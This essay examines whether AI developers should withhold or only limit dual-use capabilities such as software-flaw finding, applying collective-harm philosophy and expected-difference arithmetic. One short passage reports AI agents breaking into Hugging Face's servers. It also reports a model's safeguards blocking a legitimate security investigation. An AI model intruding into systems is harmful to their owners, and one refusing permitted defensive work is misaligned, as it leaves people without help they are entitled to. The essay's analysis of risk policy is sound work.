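# Whether to withhold or only limit AI capabilities that add a little to a shared risk

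## The choice and the terms it uses

Many capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems help wrongdoers a little and everyone else a good deal. For example, a model that explains why a program fails can help both a programmer repair it and an intruder break in. One company's release of such a model rarely does much damage by itself, since most users mean no harm and other companies sell something similar. The damage comes from many releases and many uses together. Each developer and each user therefore has to decide what to do about a harm to which they contribute only a little. A developer can withhold the capability or supply it with restrictions.

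Moral philosophers have long debated the general form of this problem, usually using car journeys or cheap clothing as examples. In 2026 it became a practical problem for AI companies, especially in computer security.

### The ten-provider example

Suppose ten providers could each offer an AI tool that finds flaws in software. If all ten offer it, about 1,000 extra serious intrusions into computer systems will occur each year. The providers do not carry out the intrusions themselves and have no agreement with each other. A victim usually cannot find out whose tool the intruder used.

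This simple version doesn't specify how the 1,000 intrusions divide among the providers, and it leaves out the tool's benefits. A fuller version, which becomes useful once it is clear how to calculate each provider's contribution, gives figures for one provider. The first provider to release the tool enables 500 intrusions a year and also lets defenders prevent 300, because they run the tool on their own software and repair what it finds.

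The figures are fictional, but the tool is close to what people can already use. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in an add-on for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites use. The AI developer Anthropic reports in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a much more expensive model, its Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Cyber in November. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, that model produced working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These are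 the companies' own counts, and outsiders have so far checked little of them. Even if the true counts are much lower, ten providers is a modest assumption.

### What the terms mean

An *aggregate harm* is one that many acts produce together, though each act contributes little or nothing noticeable. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, adds that the people involved do not intentionally coordinate. This excludes harm done by a gang or a company, which has a shared way of deciding and so can be responsible as a group. Her examples include climate change and gentrification.

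In the software case, unlike in gentrification, every intrusion has a culprit, because breaking into a hospital's network wrongs people and moving to a cheaper neighbourhood does not. Kahn makes the same point with a terrorist who blows up a lecture hall. The administrator who assigned the room also played a part in the deaths, but the terrorist is clearly responsible for them. In the ten-provider example, however, nobody is obviously responsible for the *rise* in the number of intrusions, which is the part that providers can influence.

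A *diffuse risk* is a chance of harm spread over many contributors and many possible victims, so that nobody can trace a given case to a given contributor. Risk here means the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Even whole trends are hard to trace to a cause. For example, a recorded increase in cyberattacks could come from AI assistance or merely from better detection, according to the same report.

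A *dual-use capability* serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding software flaws is one of the clearest examples, because attackers and defenders search in the same way and differ only in what they do with the flaws they find. A filter that checks only the search will therefore block both or neither. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release a model of that strength to everyone.

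A *hosted service* is a model that runs on the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor use and withdraw access. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Nobody can recall it after release. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security researcher Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper, saying that some companies control how a customer deals with the helper and others let the customer take it home. Many people call open-weight models "open source", though that term properly requires more than the weights, including the training code and data.

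*Marginal risk* is the risk a model or a release adds compared with a stated baseline, for instance the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Using a baseline keeps a provider from blaming a new product for dangers that an ordinary web search already creates. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can compound into a large increase in total risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a framework for assessing marginal risk, but notes that the framework cannot settle a release decision alone, because it has no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk and leaves out what society loses when a developer does not release.

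### Withholding and limiting

To *withhold* a capability is to provide it to no one, or to deny it to a whole class of people. To *limit* it is to restrict its form, its amount or who receives it, so that it contributes less to harm but still contributes some.

The same decision can count as withholding a capability or only limiting it, depending on whose access is in question. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations and to more than forty others that build or maintain critical software, and said that it had no plan to make the model generally available. This withheld the capability from the public but only limited it for the world as a whole, since some people were using the model.

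It is more useful to think of a range, along which a provider can move in several ways.

A developer can choose *who* gets the capability. *Trusted access* means giving it only to vetted people or organisations, and vetting can be narrow or wide. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access but disagreed about how far to go. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the top tiers of a programme with thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. According to The Standard's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*, OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

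A developer can choose *how much* each customer gets. A weekly cap on how many programs one account may scan would hinder someone searching the internet for victims more than a shop checking its own website, though it would also hinder a security firm with hundreds of clients. A high price also limits use. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for Mythos Preview, and offset this with up to $100 million in credits for the defenders it wanted to reach.

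The *form* matters at least as much. A tool might report where a flaw is but not write code to exploit it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a graded version of this that the company has tried. Approved defenders at its Blue tier get the company's general models with looser safeguards, and those at its Red tier get models trained for security work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the advanced and risky requests in the company's own test with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on that model and offers at the Red tier, completed 95.0%. OpenAI offered all three levels of access in the same month, but only a few customers had the Red tier.

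Finally, a developer can choose *when* to give access. Anthropic described its restrictions as a head start that gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers could find them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI postponed the release of its next model, Astra, and a few days later gave vetted defenders the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber. A delay reduces harm only if somebody uses the time. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, and by October it had replaced its first arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals.

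Pushed far enough, any of these settings becomes withholding. A cap of zero supplies nothing, and nor does a delay without end.

### Who decides

A *developer* designs, builds or adapts models. It decides whether to train a model to find flaws, which requests the model refuses, whom to vet, and whether to host the model or publish its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists powers the developer keeps while it hosts the model: it can gate access, monitor use and roll back a release. Once it publishes the weights, those powers pass to whoever runs a copy.

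A *business that builds on a model* might put the flaw-finder inside a product for maintaining websites. It chooses the model, which functions its customers see, and who those customers are. If the model is hosted, the provider's terms let the business add restrictions but not remove the provider's. If the business has downloaded the weights, it can add or remove restrictions. It then also carries more of the responsibility for upkeep, because the original developer cannot repair copies that other people run.

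An *individual user* has little control over which capabilities are available but a lot over how to use them. Otto could have exploited or sold the flaw he found, but he reported it. Users also choose between providers. When AI agents (models that take actions by themselves) from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation. The safeguards on Anthropic's hosted models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models, as CBS News recounts. It was fortunate that the refusal didn't prevent this use, but an attacker can also switch to another model.

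Ordinary use by people with no criminal purpose can also add to shared harms, though the stakes of each act are usually much lower.

### One large event or a steady sum

The 1,000 intrusions are a steady harm, with some every year, and each release adds to the count. Biological weapons pose a different kind of risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Releasing a model like this makes one very large event slightly more likely, though in nearly every year no such event occurs.

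A steady harm and a rare disaster can have the same expected number of victims. A certain 1,000 victims a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million victims both average 1,000 a year. But a provider can learn from the steady harm, because intrusions will show up in somebody's records, even if they are hard to attribute, and it can tighten its terms if it misjudged. Ten years without a disaster are very weak evidence that a release was safe, because they are almost equally likely whether the yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. If the disaster does happen, tightening the terms afterwards won't help its victims.

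Software flaws can lead to steady losses or to a single large disaster. Cybercrime causes steady losses of about 500 billion dollars a year worldwide, by Anthropic's rough estimate. An attack that shut down a country's power grid would be a single large disaster, and a provider that counted only ordinary intrusions would miss it.

### Two simple answers

A provider could avoid most of this work by adopting the slogan "my share is too small to matter". Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, sets out the reasoning behind it. Sometimes serious harm would shrink if enough people chose differently, yet no single choice seems to change anything. If the climate will be no worse because one person drove to work today, it is hard to see the point of taking the bus. Each of the ten providers can reason the same way, and if they all do, they all release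 the tool and the 1,000 intrusions follow. Kahn considers an account of morality significantly deficient if it leaves people exposed to harm that others cause and could foresee and avoid. The slogan also conflates two claims, that the provider's addition is tiny and that somebody else would have made it anyway, though either can be true without the other.

The opposite slogan is "any contribution to a grave harm is wrong". Philosophers have defended a similar but weaker claim. Wieland and van Oeveren propose, in a view Nefsky examines, that people have a reason to refrain from an act if doing it makes them participants in a group that harms others. They participate by adding to whatever does the damage, such as greenhouse gas, regardless of what they intend. A stronger reason to go ahead can outweigh this reason to refrain, but the slogan allows no such exception. Under it, none of the ten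 providers could supply the tool, even to people who would use it for repairs. The same grounds would rule out a textbook on software security that a future intruder will read.

A provider deciding whether to withhold or limit a capability can take the questions in order. It first considers the harm that all the contributions produce together and estimates how much its own adds. If its own seems to add nothing, it asks whether taking part could still be wrong. It then considers what rivals would supply in its absence, whether anything keeps the total within a limit, and how valuable and how necessary the capability's uses are. It chooses between withholding and limiting last, because that choice depends on all the earlier answers.

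## How small contributions add up to a large harm

How much harm a provider would prevent by not offering a capability depends on how the total harm grows as more providers offer it. If ten providers together cause 1,000 extra intrusions a year, for example, dividing the total by ten gives an estimate of 100 prevented by each provider that stays out. This method is accurate for some harms but badly wrong for others.

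A provider needs to know its *expected difference*, which is the harm its act would add in each possible case, weighted by how likely that case is. The cases here differ in how many of the other nine providers offer the tool.

### Three shapes of the same total

Suppose each provider's tool reaches intruders whom no other tool reaches, perhaps because each provider sells in a different language. Every release then adds 100 intrusions, whatever the other providers do. This harm is *additive*, so a provider can work out its own part without predicting what the others will do.

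A *saturating* harm grows quickly and then levels off. An intruder needs only one good flaw-finding tool, so a second tool mainly helps people who could not get the first. Suppose the first provider adds 500 intrusions a year, the second adds 250, and each later provider adds half as many as the one before. The tenth adds about 1, for a total of about 999. Once all ten tools are on sale, withdrawing any one of them, even the first, prevents only about one intrusion a year, because its users can move to the other nine. If each provider counts only the intrusions it could prevent by withdrawing alone, the ten counts add up to about 10 and leave out the other 990.

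A *threshold* harm occurs only if enough providers contribute to it. Suppose that the 1,000 intrusions all occur if at least six of the ten providers offer the tool, and that none occur otherwise. (Criminals might build a trade in ready-made attacks only if a few companies couldn't cut off their supply.) One provider changes the outcome only if exactly five of the other nine offer the tool. That provider then makes the *pivotal contribution*, the one that brings the total up to the threshold.

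There are 126 ways to pick five providers out of nine. If each of the nine provides with probability 1/2, the chance that exactly five do is 126 × 0.5⁹, or 0.246, and the expected difference is 246 intrusions, well over twice the average. If each provides with probability 0.9, the chance falls to 126 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁴, or 0.0074, and the expected difference falls to about 7 intrusions, because the others have almost certainly passed the threshold already.

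Both results assume that the nine decide independently. An example in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) shows how much that assumption matters. A worker can help to unionise either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers, and three other workers will come forward together if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance. Her help there is useless, because either the three manage without her or she is the only organiser. The night shift needs four organisers, and she has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join her. Each shift has a 50% chance of success if she joins it, but her help raises the chance only on the night shift.

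AI companies may also move together, for example if all nine rivals follow the market leader. If the rivals either all provide or all abstain, with equal chances, the number providing is never exactly five. Our provider's expected difference in the threshold case is then zero, although each rival still provides with probability 1/2. In the saturating case, the same coordination raises the expected difference, because half the time our provider would be the only one in the market.

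The table gives the expected difference in intrusions a year, rounded, for four beliefs about the nine rivals.

| Shape of the harm | Each provides with probability 1/2, independently | Each provides with probability 0.9, independently | All nine or none, equally likely | Any number from none to nine, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Saturating | 38 | 2 | 250 | 100 |
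| Threshold at six | 246 | 7 | 0 | 100 |

The last column describes a provider that has no idea how many rivals will join. Going from no providers to ten takes ten steps, which together add the full 1,000. The provider is equally likely to take any one of these steps, so it should expect to add a tenth of the total, however that total is divided among the steps. The best-known argument that small contributions matter uses much the same reasoning.

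### Torturers and chickens

The philosopher Derek Parfit posed a very hard version of the problem in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nefsky retells Parfit's case of the harmless torturers in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A machine with a thousand settings gives a victim electric shocks, and a thousand torturers each turn its dial up by one. The victim cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings, but he is in agony at the last one. Each torturer can claim that the pain would have been just as bad without his turn.

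Parfit believed that an act could harm someone imperceptibly, which would be enough to condemn every torturer. In a passage that Vance (2025) quotes, he also granted that some people disagree and that appealing to what groups do together would be less controversial.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to condemn the torturers without either idea. He is defending consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. He starts from cases in which most acts change nothing but some act triggers a large harm. In his example, a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected harm of the purchase is one chicken's suffering. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because if the butcher orders T chickens at a time, the customer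 has a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens.

Kagan adds that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total number of buyers, not on the buyer's place in the queue, and this matters for providers too. If exactly 25 people buy, any of them, not only the last, could have prevented the order by walking past. If 67 people buy, none of them could have prevented an order, not even the 50th customer, because 66 sales also lead to two crates. Kagan accepts that his argument gives no reason to abstain to a customer who somehow knows that exactly 66 others will buy today, since that customer knows a 67th purchase changes nothing.

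The torturers look different, because no turn of the dial seems to trigger anything. Kagan argues that the case as described is impossible. A victim asked at each setting whether he is in pain would say no at zero and plainly yes at the thousandth. If no setting ever felt different from the one before, his answer could never change. At least one turn must therefore change how he feels, and any torturer might be responsible for it. So in every such case, either each act does a little harm or some act does a lot, and a person who cannot tell where their own act falls should expect to do about the average amount of harm.

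This differs from giving everyone an equal share of the blame, which Kagan rejects with an example from Parfit. Five people save 25 lives, though four of them would have been enough. Under equal shares, each rescuer gets credit for five lives, so a fifth person could justify joining the group instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. A provider entering a full market would make the same mistake about harm if it held itself responsible for 100 intrusions. It can use the average only if its uncertainty about the other providers supports that figure.

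### Must some step make the difference?

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky denies that there has to be a triggering act. She uses one of his own examples, a village whose fishers each take one fish too many from a lake. Kagan supposes that at some point a single fish tips the population into collapse. Nefsky answers that there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that cannot, just as no single hair separates a bald man from one who is not bald. Taking many fish would then do serious damage even though taking any one of them did not.

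Her second example is a device that displays only whole kilovolts, while somebody raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. When the voltage is close to one kilovolt, the display could change at any moment. Some fluctuation in the machine or its surroundings would probably cause the change, so nobody can say that the display would have stayed at zero without the last tiny increase. Likewise, she argues, the torture victim's answer might change from no to yes at a particular turn of the dial without that turn having made the difference.

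In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell quotes both examples and thinks neither works. He argues that although "healthy" is a vague word for a fish population, the number of fish that survive and breed is not vague. Once the population falls to the point where people hesitate to call it healthy, each fish removed, or every few fish, makes recovery a bit harder, and these small harms add up.

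He accepts that the last increase on the kilovolt device may not be the decisive one. But with the fluctuation held fixed, the display still changes at some minimum voltage, so some increase, perhaps an earlier one, was necessary. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), he adds that luck can make the decisive number unknowable, but the number still exists. He also disputes the idea that only noticeable pain counts. Someone with a poor memory for sensations might report no change when the pain had grown considerably, and the extra pain would still be bad.

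For intrusions, Chappell has the stronger argument. Intruders either get into a hospital's network or they don't, so the yearly count of intrusions is a whole number. If ten releases together raise that count by 1,000, some release in the sequence must raise it by at least one.

Chappell's argument is weaker where the harm itself seems vague. A commenter on his post imagines two people with equal claims to millions of gallons of water, one of whom receives a single drop more. That doesn't seem at all unfair, though a large enough difference would be. Chappell calls this kind of case more compelling, but suspects that unfairness also comes in tiny degrees. Online reviews becoming less trustworthy as generated ones accumulate might be a harm of this kind. But for most of the harms that worry a provider of security tools, someone could in principle count the victims.

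### Slack between the act and the harm

Budolfson (2018) makes a more damaging objection in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*. He grants for the sake of argument that every collective harm has thresholds, but denies that a person's chance of crossing one is anywhere near one in n, where n is the number of people acting.

His example is a man named Richard who sells paper T-shirts online. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who reasons as Kagan does might assume a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts, and so expect each purchase to produce one more shirt on average. But anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows that his monthly sales will not reach 18,001.

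Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centered on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy is about one in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of roughly one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

Budolfson argues that real supply chains have slack of this sort at many points. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants. Ranchers mostly raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and small changes in the price of beef hardly affect the size of the herd. The buffers need not be large if they are reliable, just as one vote almost never decides an election when a candidate has a dependable lead. The distance between the present total and the nearest tipping point matters most. He accepts that someone who knew only the average might reasonably use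 it, but people usually know more.

Chappell uses the term "chunky fallacy" for the mistake of claiming that a system responds to large changes but ignores small ones, when enough small changes make up a large one. Budolfson quotes an earlier, related point by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about people who cheat on gas use. The effect of n cheats is the sum of n single effects, so if the total is a calamity, at least one of the single effects must be bad. This is correct, but it shows only that there are harmful steps somewhere between zero and n. Budolfson claims that the person deciding today is almost certainly not facing one of them.

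Chappell also warns against rounding to zero, which means treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all. Budolfson replies that the argument survives a smaller chance only if the effect grows in proportion, and Richard's extra print run stays at 5,000 however unlikely it becomes.

Nye and colleagues nevertheless think that other philosophers have successfully answered Budolfson. Uncertainty about the buffer gives their view some support. Suppose the T-shirt customer allows a 1% chance that past sales are a poor guide this month, because a celebrity might wear the shirt, and that any total up to 40,000 would then be equally likely. The chance of being pivotal rises to about one in 4 million, and the expected effect rises to 1/800 of a shirt. That effect is still far less than one shirt, but it is some 20,000 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance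 that past sales are a poor guide.

A provider facing the threshold harm can reason the same way. If it is 80% sure that each rival will provide the capability with probability 0.9, and otherwise has no idea how many will, then its own decision to provide adds about 26 intrusions in expectation. That figure is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the 7 intrusions from the confident forecast and 20% on the average of 100.

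Budolfson's objection therefore holds for threshold harms when the decider has good evidence that the total is far from the tipping point. It also holds for saturating harms in a crowded market, because rivals already serve the same intruders. It fails for additive harms, where all 100 intrusions add to the total.

### A rare drive and a weekly one

Nefsky later raised a different objection, that expected difference gives implausible verdicts even when calculated correctly. *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* compares two drivers. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies constantly, and drives a large car along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms Green lives in a tiny apartment and walks, cycles or takes public transport, but occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. Nefsky stipulates that one of Lavish's drives produces the same emissions and pleasure as one of Green's.

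Perhaps neither drive has any appreciable expected harm. If Lavish's trip pushed emissions past some dangerous level, other drivers would have done so an instant later anyway. The philosopher John Broome replies that weather is chaotic, so even an instant's difference could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to spare people as to hurt them, so the two possibilities cancel out. She leaves open one small chance of harm, which is that global emissions might peak exactly at a dangerous level, making every drive before the peak necessary to reach it. If that chance is too small to outweigh the fun, Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday, which Nefsky finds unbelievable.

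Suppose instead that the expected harm of one drive does outweigh the pleasure. Then Green also acts wrongly when she drives out to go hiking, because her drive has the same expected harm and pleasure. Nefsky finds this almost as hard to accept. One reply is that Green deserves less criticism because she does such things less often, but Nefsky answers that Green doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong at all. Another reply is that a rare treat gives more pleasure. Nefsky says that it need not, since habit can make a drive more enjoyable, and that Green shouldn't need a special thrill to justify one trip anyway.

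Nye and colleagues separate two questions that are conflated in this dilemma: how strong a person's reason to refrain is, and whether the act is wrong. The strength of the reason can be proportional to the expected harm, while wrongness depends on further matters, such as whether other people ought to blame her. Nefsky herself does not deny that Green has some climate-related reason to stay at home. On this reading, expected difference measures the strength of a reason but does not determine when it becomes a duty. Nefsky suggests that people have a duty to keep their total contribution low enough over time.

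The dilemma troubles AI users more than AI providers. A programmer who once a year asks a model for something that might slightly help an intruder is much like Green. A company whose release adds 100 intrusions to an additive total is not, because 100 intrusions have many victims, and having released nothing harmful for five years would not excuse it. But if nine rivals already saturate the market, the company's position resembles the one in which Lavish's drives seem harmless. Its release looks acceptable taken alone, and so does each of the other nine. Judging each release by the difference it is expected to make cannot show that any of them is wrong. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), another of Chappell's posts, accepts the corresponding verdict for a person whose cooperation is certain to be futile, and blames the others who are determined to do harm.

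### Three developers and one catastrophe

When a harm can happen only once, each additional contributor adds less to the risk. Suppose that three developers are trying to build a superintelligent system capable enough to kill everyone. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, and any system they build has only a 10% chance of being safe. The first system built determines the outcome, since a safe one would stop any dangerous successor.

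With three developers, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If success leads to catastrophe 90% of the time, the total risk is 89.28%. The risk would be 86.4% with two developers and 72% with one. The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points, whereas an equal share of the total would be nearly 30. The catastrophe is *overdetermined*, meaning that it has more causes than it needs, so removing any one developer barely lowers the risk, even though removing all three would eliminate it.

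The small figure for the third developer depends heavily on assuming a very high risk from each project, which leaves little for a newcomer to add. If each project alone carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, independently of the others, two would carry 1.99% and three about 2.97%, and the third would add almost exactly a third of the total. The risks are therefore close to additive when disasters are rare, and a developer that poses a biological-weapons risk of one in a thousand a year adds nearly that much to the total even if two others pose the same risk.

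How much each project adds to the risk also depends on whether the projects succeed or fail independently. If all three rely on the same technology, which either works or does not, one developer alone brings the risk to 72% and the others add nothing. Competition can increase what a newcomer adds. If a third entrant makes everyone hurry and the chance of a safe system falls from 10% to 5%, the total risk rises to about 94%, and the newcomer adds nearly 8 points instead of 3.

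### Telling the shapes apart

The most direct evidence comes from earlier arrivals and departures. If the number of intrusions rose by a similar amount after the second, fourth and seventh companies released their tools, the harm is probably additive. If each rise was smaller than the last, it is saturating. However, an increase of 100 will not be noticeable in a yearly count that varies by several thousand, so an unchanged count after one release is poor evidence that the release had no effect. It is also risky to generalise from a single early release, a mistake Chappell calls the first-increment fallacy. The first release's effect will be larger than that of later releases if the harm saturates, and smaller than that of some later releases if there is a threshold.

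Overlap between users is often easier to observe. When users banned by one provider turn up at a competitor within days, the providers are serving the same intruders and the harm is saturating. If intruders depend on something only one product offers, such as a language, a low price or a link to other software, each product's addition to the harm will be closer to separate.

Anyone who claims that a harm has a threshold needs to be able to describe the mechanism that creates it. For example, a company's security team might be able to repair only twenty serious flaws a week, so that the twenty-first goes unrepaired and an intruder finds it. A provider that claims to be safely below a threshold, or hopelessly above one, is guessing unless it can describe such a mechanism. Knowing the mechanism lets the provider ask Budolfson's question of how far away the tipping point is and how reliable the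 gap has been.

An assessment of the harm should count the tipping points. A single security team has one limit on the work it can handle, but a release that sends extra work to thousands of teams with different limits and workloads will push some past their limits almost every week. Similarly, in Kagan's example, a butcher orders a new crate after every 25 sales, and nobody can predict the day's sales closely enough to know which purchase will trigger an order. When tipping points are closer together than the range of uncertainty about the total, the harm can be treated as additive.

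Often the evidence doesn't show which shape applies, so the provider has to weigh each one by how likely it is. Suppose it sees a 90% chance that the market is saturated, with all nine rivals in place, and a 10% chance that the harm is additive. Its expected difference is 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 100, or about 11 intrusions a year, and 10 of those come from the additive case, which it considers unlikely.

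## Whether a contribution that changes nothing can still be wrong

Once nine providers sell the flaw-finding tool and the harm has levelled off, a tenth release is expected to add only about one intrusion a year to a total of 999. If intruders spread evenly over the ten products, they would use the tenth in about 100 intrusions a year, 99 of which would otherwise have been carried out with a rival's product. The tenth provider would therefore play a part in a good deal of harm, even though staying out would prevent almost none of it.

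Philosophers disagree about what someone in this position owes. Their examples mostly involve driving or thirst, so their answers need some adapting to fit a company. Suppose for now that the tenth tool gives defenders nothing they couldn't buy elsewhere, so its benefits don't settle the matter.

### The Sunday driver

One answer is that the tenth provider has no duty to hold back. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and concluded that none was defensible. His best-known example is a person who drives a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday afternoon. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, gives the core of the argument, which is that no single driver emits enough to cause harm alone, so none has an obligation to stop.

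Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, later called such drives "joyguzzling". They defend the limited claim that no moral requirement forbids emitting *reasonable* amounts of greenhouse gas purely for enjoyment. The paper addresses the possible objections that joyguzzling displays a vice, contributes to harm, has negative expected value or exceeds the driver's fair share of emissions. In a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'* (2018), they point to the "fiendish complexity" of the causal pathways between one car's exhaust and a storm or a drought. They also allow that refraining may be the best or most virtuous choice. The lecture notes *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)* list further concessions in the 2005 chapter, including that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps feel guilty and bring up their children to feel the same, although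 the chapter denies that they have a duty to stop.

The denial draws support from the familiar idea that people don't have to make sacrifices they know to be futile. Budolfson defends a qualified version of this idea. For the tenth provider, giving up a product is a sacrifice, and giving it up to prevent one intrusion out of 999 is close to futile.

Hindriks objects that this answer conflicts with common sense. People carpool, recycle and form human chains to rescue drowning swimmers, so they apparently believe they can contribute something. The human chain is a weak example because it breaks if one person lets go. Carpooling is a better one, but a defender of joyguzzling can reply that carpooling is good but not morally required.

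Hindriks raises a second objection. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that individuals have no duty to refrain from joyguzzling (driving a gas-guzzling car for fun), because one drive makes no difference, but that they should encourage their governments to make activities like it illegal. Hindriks doubts that he can consistently hold both views. One citizen's letter seldom changes a law, so if a lack of effect cancels the duty not to go for the drive, it seems to cancel the duty to write the letter too.

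This difficulty is much smaller for an AI company. A firm that is one of ten in its industry can give a regulator evidence about misuse, comment on a draft law and publicly commit to obeying one. Its political efforts might well prevent more intrusions than withdrawing its product would. On this view, the tenth provider may release the tool without limits but should press for rules that bind all ten.

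The argument from causal complexity supports the case for releasing less well when we move from cars to software. A tool can lead to a break-in at a hospital's network through the actions of a single intruder, so the provider can't argue that the causal path is extremely complex. The provider can argue only that the intruder would have used another tool.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks the argument for joyguzzling goes wrong earlier, in assuming that an act that makes no difference does nothing useful. Her main example comes from Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart that will carry it to the men. If everyone pours, every man gets a pint. But one person's pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little to change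 how anybody feels.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, explains that Nefsky distinguishes three ways an act can relate to an outcome. It can be *part of the cause*, as each vote for a winning candidate is. It can *make a difference*, as a vote does if the result would have been different without it. Or it can *help*, which means contributing in a way that isn't superfluous. An act can be part of the cause and still be superfluous. If passengers keep a leaking ship afloat by scooping out water, each bucketful is part of the reason it stays afloat. But if the ship also has infallible pumps that would start in time if the passengers fell behind, the bucketfuls are superfluous because the pumps would have kept it afloat anyway.

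According to Nefsky, an act can help even though it makes no difference. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* sets out Nefsky's condition for this. An act that could be part of the cause of an outcome can help to bring it about if and only if, at the time of the act, the outcome might still not happen, partly because too few people act that way. In the desert case, the men might go thirsty because too few people pour, so each person has a reason to pour.

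Kahn applies the same thought to harms. People have a reason to refrain while the harm is still "up in the air" and enough restraint could prevent it. If the harm is bound to happen whatever people like them do, they are free to act.

In her 2023 paper, Nefsky argues that every account needs some explanation of how a single contribution could help. Fairness or solidarity may add further reasons to pour in a pint of water. But someone who asks what good a pint would do wants to know how it could help the thirsty men, and if it couldn't, it is hard to see why pouring it away would be fair or show solidarity.

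If the tenth provider's rivals might still withdraw, Nefsky's condition holds and the provider has a reason to stay out. But if all nine are certain to keep selling, the total will be close to 1,000 whatever the tenth does, and staying out is as superfluous as a bucketful on the ship with pumps.

However, the condition requires only a possibility, no matter how small. In the saturating example, three providers enable 875 intrusions and four enable about 938, so seven of the ten providers would have to withdraw to bring the total below 900. Suppose that each of a company's nine rivals independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing. If the company withdraws, the chance that at least six rivals do too is about one in 16,000. That chance meets the condition, but a company could reasonably doubt that it gives them much reason to withdraw.

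Asker judges Nefsky's theory by the standards that Nefsky applies to rival theories. A solution should find a reason to act that a minor pleasure or convenience wouldn't outweigh, and it should find one in all the cases that people worry about. It should also explain why people should do the particular thing that would prevent the harm if enough of them did it. Asker argues that Nefsky's appeal to helping can't meet the first two standards together and also fails the third.

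Fanciullo takes the criticism further by changing the desert case so that a machine replaces all the other donors and will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding a pint now looks pointless, because it will make no noticeable difference whether it joins 9,999 others or arrives alone. But the men might still go thirsty for lack of water, so Nefsky's condition seems to be met. A defender could reply that the condition concerns a lack of *acts*, and machines don't act. Fanciullo therefore imagines 9,999 machines holding one pint each, every one as likely to contribute as a human donor would be. He finds it implausible that the reason to add a pint should disappear merely because machines have replaced people, and even less plausible if everyone else on Earth will die without the water.

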